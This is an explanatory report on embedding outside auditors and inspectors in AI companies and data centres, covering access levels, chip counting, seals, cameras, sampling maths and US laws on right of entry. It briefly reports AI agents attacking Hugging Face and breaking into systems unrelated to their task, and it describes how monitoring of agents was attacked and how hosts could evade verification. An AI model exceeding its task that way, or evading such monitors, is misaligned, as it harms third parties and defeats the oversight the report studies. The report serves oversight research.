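# Third-party auditors inside AI companies and data centres: physical access and legal status

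## What third-party auditors are and how they came to work inside AI companies

A third-party auditor, in artificial intelligence, is a person or organisation outside both an AI company and its customers that checks the company's claims or conduct. Some claims are about a model, for example that it will refuse to help someone build a biological weapon. Others are about the company, for example that it monitors its own AI agents or follows its published safety policy. For years auditors worked mostly from outside, with limited access to the model and whatever documents the company chose to send. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began giving outsiders a longer-term place inside their operations. In December six companies agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Some proposals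 would go further by stationing inspectors in the data centres where the models run.

### Auditors, inspectors and hosts

Many of the organisations that do this work call themselves evaluators or assessors. These more modest titles are partly justified, because a financial auditor compares a firm's books with written accounting standards, and AI has no standards as settled as those. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) carried a November statement in which OpenAI conceded that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. A third-party auditor is anyone outside the company whose job is to check it, whatever title they use.

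An embedded auditor works continuously on the company's premises or systems, with access close to an employee's. The host is the company or state whose premises the auditor enters. An inspector may run the same checks in the same place, but enters under a power granted by law or treaty, so access does not depend on the host's consent alone. A resident inspector is one whom an agency assigns permanently to a single site, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. The outsiders now at Anthropic and OpenAI are auditors, since they are there with the companies' permission.

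How long auditors stay matters as much as how they gained access. A visitor comes on a date the host knows, with a list of questions, and sees the place as it is that day, while an auditor with a permanent desk can watch work in progress, hear about problems before they are written up, and check a month later whether they were fixed. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers made three visits to OpenAI, totalling six days, to investigate, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). At Anthropic, six people from the nonprofit METR have office space and company hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

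OpenAI uses "embedded" to describe both a six-person team from the research group Apollo Research that will stay four months and a six-week engagement with another group, Transluce. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls these short-term pilots, which seems right. Four months is long enough for a team to see a lot of ordinary work, but OpenAI knows when the team will leave.

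### Offices and data centres

An AI company's offices hold its staff, records and internal tools, so an auditor there can read code and test results and then ask the engineer who produced them what they mean. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the material OpenAI has offered its assessors includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Nearly all of this is digital, so in principle an auditor could examine it from anywhere, but companies are more willing to show secrets on machines they control. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment.

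Working in the office also lets auditors talk to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in the Boise State Public Radio story that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. But being in the office doesn't necessarily give auditors access to everything staff discuss. Von Arx also complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack, the messaging tool staff use to talk to one another.

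Data centres hold the chips on which companies train and run models. They also hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Auditors there have few people to interview and few documents to read, and the things worth checking are largely physical: how many chips there are, whether they match what the company declared, and how they are connected.

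AI developers often use data centres that belong to other companies. OpenAI has rented computing capacity from Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. An auditor therefore needs permission from the data centre's owner as well as the developer, and the owner may have other tenants with secrets to protect. The data centre may also be in a different country from the developer's offices, and so subject to different laws. The arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI have announced cover offices and internal systems, which are easier to open to auditors than data centres.

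### Contract, statute and treaty

All current access at the two companies is by contract. The company and the auditor agree on what the auditor may see, for how long, and what may be published. This arrangement is quick and can allow deep access if the company wants it, but it also lets the company choose its own examiner. Reuters journalists saw one contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, they reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. Some experts told them that without agreed standards and legislation, evaluators would be at the mercy of the companies they examine.

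A statute can change auditors' access in two ways, which people tend to confuse. It can give officials a power to enter, which is how bank supervisors come to work inside banks. Or it can require the company to hire an auditor, who still comes in by contract, though the company is no longer free to go without one. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions the safety audits that Illinois has legislated for, alongside a new Californian process for validating AI auditors. The Illinois legislation is of the second, weaker kind, because it creates a duty to have an audit but doesn't by itself give the auditor a right to enter.

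No treaty commits states to admit inspectors to AI facilities. For nuclear facilities, states have promised one another by treaty to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The company that runs a nuclear site is not a party to the treaty, so its government has to require it to admit the inspectors, usually through a domestic law.

### From informal pilots to desks and badges

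METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has been involved at nearly every stage of the change. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude in 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, worked with both companies on testing the models. METR has rejected the description of this work as auditing, though many people saw it that way. It called the work informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and said that it had provided no meaningful oversight.

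Its first reason was that the staff had signed non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Second, nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a decision to release a model. Third, the access was too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI provided several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let the testers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), and they never had the version released to the public, which was better at some of the relevant skills. These points are still worth checking in any new arrangement, including one where auditors work in the company's offices.

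By October 2025 METR had access to more information. It reviewed the unredacted draft of a risk report by Anthropic and, according to METR (2025), followed up on the company's arguments and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Testing now extended to the company's own defences, which an outsider with a customer account could not have reached. But most evaluators worked on what Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, called a "limited, precarious and often remote basis".

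On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals to do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei argued this was needed because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents breaking into systems that had nothing to do with their task. Embedded evaluators are the first of three steps in the essay, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

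Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in letting outsiders verify a company's promise to slow down. The evaluators are to have "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they can check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Assessing training is the strongest argument for keeping evaluators on site rather than having them visit, since training takes a long time and a test of the finished model may come too late. The pledge included desks and access badges, as Ough noted, and a right to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, though the people embedded in banks are government supervisors with legal authority, while METR is a nonprofit with a contract.

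OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In a longer statement, he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they begin (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted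 most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers still have to take a good deal on trust, but they are now trusting METR as well as Anthropic. This is an improvement, though a smaller one than "independent assessment" might suggest.

OpenAI named its four embedded assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Critics immediately said this was not the employee-like access Altman had promised. Probably the most serious complaint came from thezvi, who said that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first job on Amodei's list.

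Also in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation should cover embedded evaluators, which it lists as a separate principle from testing and auditing. If Congress or a state enacted this, evaluators' presence inside a company would no longer be at the company's discretion.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after the September pledges but before their first results, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long and voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

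The signatories accept four layers of "controls and audits". Each company will run internal controls on its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and empower an internal team to make sure the controls work. For the third layer, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Each company will also designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the whole arrangement.

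That clause says nothing about premises, length of stay, access to staff or publication, so a company could satisfy it with an auditor who never enters the building. Because "as intended" means as the company intended, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns; plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on pacing. The signatories agreed only that "over time, it may make sense" to write the steps into law.

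The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out on 6 December what each of the six had agreed to:

| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor; set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
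| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum in-house standards for the controls; try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan noted that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. This could let the auditor comment on the standards in draft, but it could equally mean that the company signs a contract on 31 December and the auditor has little to assess.

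The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether the controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean a yearly review or a daily presence on site. OpenAI has already said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so a time-limited pilot may well count toward them.

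The government may want more than this. In a television interview in October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would give officials a role closer to an inspector's, in addition to the auditors' work. Nothing in the December deadlines reflects this idea.

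### What a host or an auditor needs to know

Anyone setting up one of these arrangements, or deciding whether to believe its results, first needs to know whether an auditor's presence changes how people behave. The case for embedding auditors assumes that people cut fewer corners with an outsider in the room, or that the outsider catches them when they do. That may be true, but people might also move awkward conversations to a channel the outsider can't read.

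Working inside a company may also expose auditors to interference, because rivals, criminals and foreign governments would all like to have an embedded auditor's badge and laptop. The companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. According to The Indian Express, one measure under discussion is to have employees observe the embedded teams as they work. Such observers can protect trade secrets, but they can also make engineers hesitate to speak frankly.

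An auditor who enters an AI company or data centre under a contract has the rights in that contract and any that the general law adds. It is unclear whether those rights are enough if the auditor finds something serious and the host withdraws their access.

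## Deciding what has to be checked on the premises

Access takes up both sides' time and exposes the host's secrets, so it makes sense for auditors to start from the claim they are checking and request the least access that could show it to be false. They can work this out by supposing the claim is false and asking where the evidence would be. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. If a company skipped a step in its safety policy, the evidence is in its records and its employees' memories. If the company has 10,000 more chips than it declared, the chips are in a building, possibly behind a locked door.

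### From a claim to the access it needs

Checking some claims requires several kinds of access. Suppose a company says it has trained no model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such rules into declared and undeclared uses of chips. For declared uses, an auditor has to confirm that the company trained its models as it reports, which takes training records, code and a machine to rerun parts of the work. For undeclared uses, the auditor has to account for what all the known chips were doing, which requires knowing how many there are. Somebody also has to rule out data centres that the company never mentioned, which can't be done by inspecting the declared ones.

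Outsiders can look for undeclared sites without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that need no access, including checks of satellite images, electricity use, customs records and large payments. It also lists ways to evade them, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones.

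An auditor can also test a public model's behaviour from anywhere, but must confirm that the system tested is the one customers use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a company can change a model's instructions, filters or tools without changing the model, and that even modest changes can alter the risk. They also note that a company runs many models at once, so an auditor might find the best-known product well controlled and never hear of a riskier internal one.

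An auditor needs access to the company's systems and staff to learn about internal models, check whether managers followed the release procedure, and test whether the company's monitoring catches its own agents. METR tested this last point at Anthropic by attacking the monitoring. Interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues note that their usefulness depends on whether people who are in on a violation can lie without being caught.

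That leaves claims about the chips themselves, including whether anyone has tampered with them and whether they are running. The host's records can support such claims, but the host wrote those records, so someone has to check them against the equipment.

### How far into the model an auditor can see

The usual terms for access to a model come from security and software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI audits. With black-box access, an auditor can only send in questions and read the answers, which is mostly how voluntary outside audits of the leading models worked at the time. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the weights and the activations (the numbers the model computes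 as it runs) and fine-tune the model.

Fine-tuning matters because a model trained to refuse a dangerous request may still contain the answer, and a little more training can bring it out. An auditor limited to black-box access would see only the refusals. The outsiders who tested GPT-4 in 2023 were limited in this way.

Casper and colleagues added the term outside-the-box access, which covers everything around the model: code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor can use this material to trace a fault to its cause or to design better tests. It does not replace white-box access, because an auditor cannot run anything with documents alone, but it can show what data went into the model, which an auditor cannot see from the weights.

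The most useful category for someone negotiating access may be what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. This allows the same attacks, fine-tuning tests and internal examinations as full white-box access. A host can therefore keep the weights to itself without weakening these tests, provided the auditor can work on the host's machines.

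In principle, the auditor could evaluate a model over a network. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" and considered how to make remote evaluation secure instead. Auditors have since worked from desks at Anthropic, so on-site evaluation is no longer unfeasible. Remote methods were still at an early stage in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues reported then that developers had tried software that hides the model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company, but only on small systems that were not in production.

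### Four levels of assurance

Readers can't judge how far to trust an audit's result just from knowing what access the auditor had. To help them judge, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much error or deceit could still get past the auditor. Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
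|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, mostly to one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems nobody sampled; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
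| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; compromised chip supply | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; adds short-notice inspections of buildings and tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

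Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A long-term desk inside a company gives an auditor some of the continuity that the third level calls for, but doesn't by itself give them authority to examine any system or decision.

At the third level, auditors still assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended. At the fourth, they assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers therefore check the same things separately, and another team attacks the verification equipment. Inspectors visit unannounced. Engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering, which destroys the chips. Chips also produce signed evidence of their identity and condition, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting computing power missing from the accounts.

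In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought this level was not yet feasible, but might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. One obstacle is that auditors would have to be confident that nobody was keeping anything important from them, even though an employee could carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. Another is that the information auditors most want is often what the company most needs to protect. Conclusions also go out of date quickly, since a company can switch off a safety feature almost instantly.

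Embedded auditors are their low-tech answer to this last problem. A more technical one is the data diode, which would let a small, agreed stream of information out of a data centre but no commands in.

Physical inspection appears only at the fourth level. It protects against a host that lies, so anyone who asks for it should be ready to explain why the claim is important enough to need that protection.

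### Checks inside a data centre

An inspector usually arrives with the host's inventory, so the obvious first step is a count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors looking for a random sample of the listed chips and matching each one to its unique identifier. This shows that the sampled chips were there that day but can't reveal chips the host left off the list, so the inspector should also pick places on the floor at random and check whether the equipment there is listed. Financial auditors do the same with warehouse stock.

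A determined cheat can copy printed serial numbers. A secret key inside the chip is a better identifier, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a government with physical access.

After the count, the inspector can seal the servers. An unbroken seal suggests that nobody has opened the server since the last visit, but somebody has to come back to check it. Seals don't prevent tampering, and an operator can change the software without breaking them. Where engineers often replace failed parts, the two sides also need a procedure for breaking and renewing seals.

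Cameras cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would install their own cameras and point them at the chips to see whether anyone removes, adds or modifies any. A camera misses whatever is out of frame, and a host that controls the feed could substitute an old recording.

Watching the entrances is less intrusive than filming the equipment. The host and the inspectors jointly monitor what goes in and out, which can catch a lorry taking chips away or bringing in undeclared ones. It does little to stop someone sending model weights out over the network, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides might also monitor network traffic.

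All these checks depend on the inspector knowing about the whole building. To look for hidden rooms, an inspector can compare the architect's drawings with the structure, measure walls, and follow power cables and cooling pipes to where they end. Nuclear inspectors verify the design of a plant in much the same way. The survey needs repeating after any building work.

A hidden hall of chips also needs electricity, so an inspector can compare the site's power use with what the declared chips should draw. Scher and Thiergart say this is difficult where old and new chips, or AI and ordinary chips, share a building. They put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At a site of that size, a 5% error in the expected power draw could hide 5,000 chips.

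Confirming that hardware is off is simpler. The operator can disconnect the whole site, and an inspector who knows about any generators can confirm this from the power draw and a thermal image. Or the operator can unplug only the AI servers, and cameras or visits can confirm that. Scher and Thiergart give the example of AI chips stacked on a table, which are plainly not in use.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as reliable even when other checks leave doubt, since an operator can cut the power to all the chips from one point. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require hardware that nobody can verify to be shut down and continually checked to make sure it stays off. But an inspector can't tell from seeing that chips are off what they were used for before, and shutting down a whole site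 also stops any legitimate work there.

Researchers rate most of these checks as technically ready. Scher and Thiergart give a grade of High when they know of no major technological hurdle, and they estimate how long design and installation would take. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses High in much the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Some of the grades apply to a broader category than the individual check.

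| Check | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | High, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Seals and other signs of tampering | High, 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Cameras | High, as part of ongoing monitoring | Barnett and colleagues |
| Watching entrances | High, under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Surveying the building | High for periodic inspections, the nearest category | Barnett and colleagues |
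| Confirming that hardware is off | High for controls at the data centre, the nearest category | Barnett and colleagues |
| Physical inspection as a whole | Currently deployable | Ansari |

These grades cover only the technology, not the host's reluctance. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. The agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher worked on two of them and Ansari cites the grade that Barnett and colleagues gave to inspections. Still, counting chips and watching doors are ordinary tasks that people could probably start soon. The estimate for seals is less certain, because some kinds of tamper evidence would need new chips.

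### How many servers to check

A large data centre has too many servers for an inspector to open them all. Suppose that the host has altered a share *p* of the servers, and that the inspector picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on an unaltered server. The chance of finding at least one altered server is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the inspector needs:

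*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The inspector needs to make 299 checks if the host has altered 1% of the servers, and 2,995 if it has altered 0.1%. Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same results, 300 and 3,000, and is easier to do mentally. An inspector who made only 300 checks when 0.1% of the servers were altered would have a 26% chance of finding an altered one.

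The size of the site makes little difference to these figures if the site is much larger than the sample. A small site needs somewhat fewer checks because the inspector never opens the same server twice. With 10 altered servers among 1,000, about 260 checks are enough. But for the same *p*, the inspector could miss far more altered servers at a large site. One per cent of 100,000 servers is 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips if each server holds eight. It is better to decide first how many altered servers would be dangerous, and calculate *p* from that.

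The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every altered server they open. If they recognise only half, they need about 600 checks instead of 300.

Sampling doesn't work if the host chooses the racks. A host that knows where the altered servers are will offer the others, so 3,000 checks will find no more than three would. Closing part of the building has the same effect if the altered servers are there, even if the host has a genuine reason, such as protecting another customer's secrets. If the host learns long in advance which servers the inspector will open, it has time to swap them. The inspector should walk the floor to check that the list of server positions is complete, then draw the sample from it on the spot.

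Checking whole racks to save time also weakens the result. If each rack holds four servers, an inspector can reach 300 by checking every server in 75 racks. But if the host altered every server in 1% of the racks, those 300 checks amount to only 75 independent picks, and the chance of finding an altered server falls to 53%.

### Whether sensors could replace visits

At ten minutes a server, checking 300 servers takes 50 hours and checking 3,000 takes 500. Ansari describes physical inspections as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring, which is true of visits but less true of an inspector who stays on site. A more serious difficulty is that an inspector looking at a rack cannot tell whether its chips are running a forbidden training job or answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues think the chips would probably need to log their activity for inspections to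 detect unauthorised training.

The remote methods that might answer this are mostly not ready. Ansari judges that counting operations on the chip and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model both need more research. Locating a chip by timing its replies to distant servers is closer to ready, but reveals only where the chip is. Electricity monitoring is available now for rough detection, but on its own cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Researchers have built software that identifies AI training from power use, network traffic and similar readings with 95% accuracy, but they tested it where users were not trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart think a government could tolerate a 20% slowdown in training to disguise it as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model.

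Sensors don't remove the need for people either, because a meter in the host's building is only as trustworthy as the people who installed and maintained it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could get temporary access to the code, confirm that certain chips are running an approved model, and record their power draw. The inspector would then only need to watch for departures from this baseline, but would have to return often if the host often changed its models. Baker and colleagues likewise consider devices that intercept data passing between chips useful only if both sides have vetted them.

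Inspectors can also limit what software can do without seeing its code. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections can carry text answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that groups would have to exchange to train a big model together. An inspector can check the cables and network equipment, and a camera can show whether anyone changes them.

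However, such limits could interfere with permitted work on images or video. They may also become less effective, because researchers are getting better at training models over slow connections. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras. Their regime would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and some of the automated methods they discuss would later reduce the inspectors' work. That order seems right because inspectors, though expensive, are available now, and someone will have to install the sensors and return unannounced to check whether anyone has touched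 them.

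## Obtaining a legal right of entry

A host can turn away anyone who returns unannounced, unless a law gives that person a right to enter. California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI safety laws since 2025, but none of those laws gives an auditor or an official an express right to enter an AI company's offices or a data centre. The European Union has given officials an express right to enter the premises of large online platforms and of cloud companies that serve banks.

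### When the host changes its mind

In American law, permission to enter someone's property is normally a licence, which the owner can withdraw even if doing so breaks a contract. The Supreme Court applied this rule in Marrone v. Washington Jockey Club (1913), in which a racetrack had turned away a racegoer with a valid ticket. The racegoer could sue for breach of contract, but the ticket gave no right to be on the track. An embedded auditor is in much the same position if the company revokes their access. Staying would be trespass, and a lawsuit would probably end in damages, long after the evidence had gone.

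A well-drafted contract makes it harder for the host to withdraw access. The two sides can agree on a notice period, list the only grounds for ending access early, and name an arbitrator who can rule within days. They can also agree that the auditor will tell the company's board, and perhaps a regulator, if the host shuts the auditor out. This term is probably worth more than a claim for damages, because companies invite auditors mainly to make their own claims credible.

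Few such terms are standard yet. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that it would be "really difficult" for the companies and evaluators to settle them on their own. Fathom helped draft a federal bill that would settle some of them, so Freedman has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible.

A host can't cancel a right of entry that comes from a statute. The right doesn't by itself allow an official to enter by force, so an official who is refused entry will usually have to go to court, as an auditor with a contract would. But a judge applying a statute can order the host to let the official in. A statute also applies to companies that would never have invited anyone in.

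### What the American laws give access to

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outsiders only documents, and gives auditors little that the public doesn't also get. Large developers must publish a safety framework, their plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send summaries of their assessments of the models they use internally to the state. Reports of serious incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek fines, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, in which the legislature states its intent "to create more transparency".

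Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate AI auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The law's text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) expressly lets developers decline to hire an IVO or have an audit, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. IVOs get no right to see models or documents or to enter buildings. A developer that invites one gets a modest benefit, because an audit to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from its AI.

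The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. If anything, this limits who a company can let in. SB 813 defines covered audits as those that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary arrangement like METR's at Anthropic may not count.

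New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment dropped this requirement, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under it, companies send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department's examiners can inspect banks under other laws, but the RAISE Act's transparency and reporting rules do not authorise them to inspect AI companies.

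Illinois, unlike California and New York, makes developers hire an auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to retain an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents.

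That wording covers documents, but doesn't mention staff, computer systems or buildings. The company's premises come up only in a list of restrictions that a developer may impose to protect its secrets, such as requiring the auditor to review the materials on site. An auditor could therefore spend weeks in the building without a right to enter any room except the one set aside for reading.

Illinois law makes it a violation for a company to go without an audit, but does not separately list obstructing one. The state's Attorney General could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials isn't the audit the law requires. Only the Attorney General can bring that case, so an auditor whom the company refuses would have to either sue under the contract or persuade the Attorney General to act.

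The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a stronger proposal before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. It would require yearly compliance audits of developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

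The bill would give both the yearly auditor and the IVO timely access to the materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for their work. Whether "systems" includes the machines in a data centre is debatable. The bill requires safety frameworks to cover the security of model weights, which would be hard to assess without seeing who can reach the servers. However, legislators usually state explicitly when inspectors may enter a building, and the bill's audit and IVO provisions contain no such statement. A developer could therefore argue that giving the IVO a login was enough to comply.

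Under the bill, a court could settle the dispute. Refusing access would itself be a violation, unlike in Illinois, and the US Attorney General could seek an injunction as well as a fine. An IVO would also have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. CNBC reported that OpenAI supports the bill's IVO provision. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law require developers to engage an independent evaluator, and that governments and industry ensure evaluators have "sufficient access to frontier models", but its summary doesn't mention premises.

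### Deadlines and fines

New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Illinois and the federal bill also use 72 hours. New York's maximum fines were originally ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

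| Law or bill | Access for outsiders | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Officials receive reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | None | None | No fine for developers |
| California AB 1405 | None | None | Auditors can lose their registration and face referral to the Attorney General |
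| New York RAISE Act | Officials receive reports | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors see necessary materials | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Federal FRONTIER Act bill | Auditors and IVOs have access to materials, records, staff and systems | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

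In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If an auditor on the premises finds evidence that strong and tells the company, the 72 hours probably start then.

Definitions of a reportable incident also differ. In New York and Illinois, a theft of model weights is reportable as such only if it results in death or bodily injury. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no such condition, so a developer would have to report the theft even if no one was hurt. This rule is much more useful to an auditor checking security.

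### When an official needs a warrant

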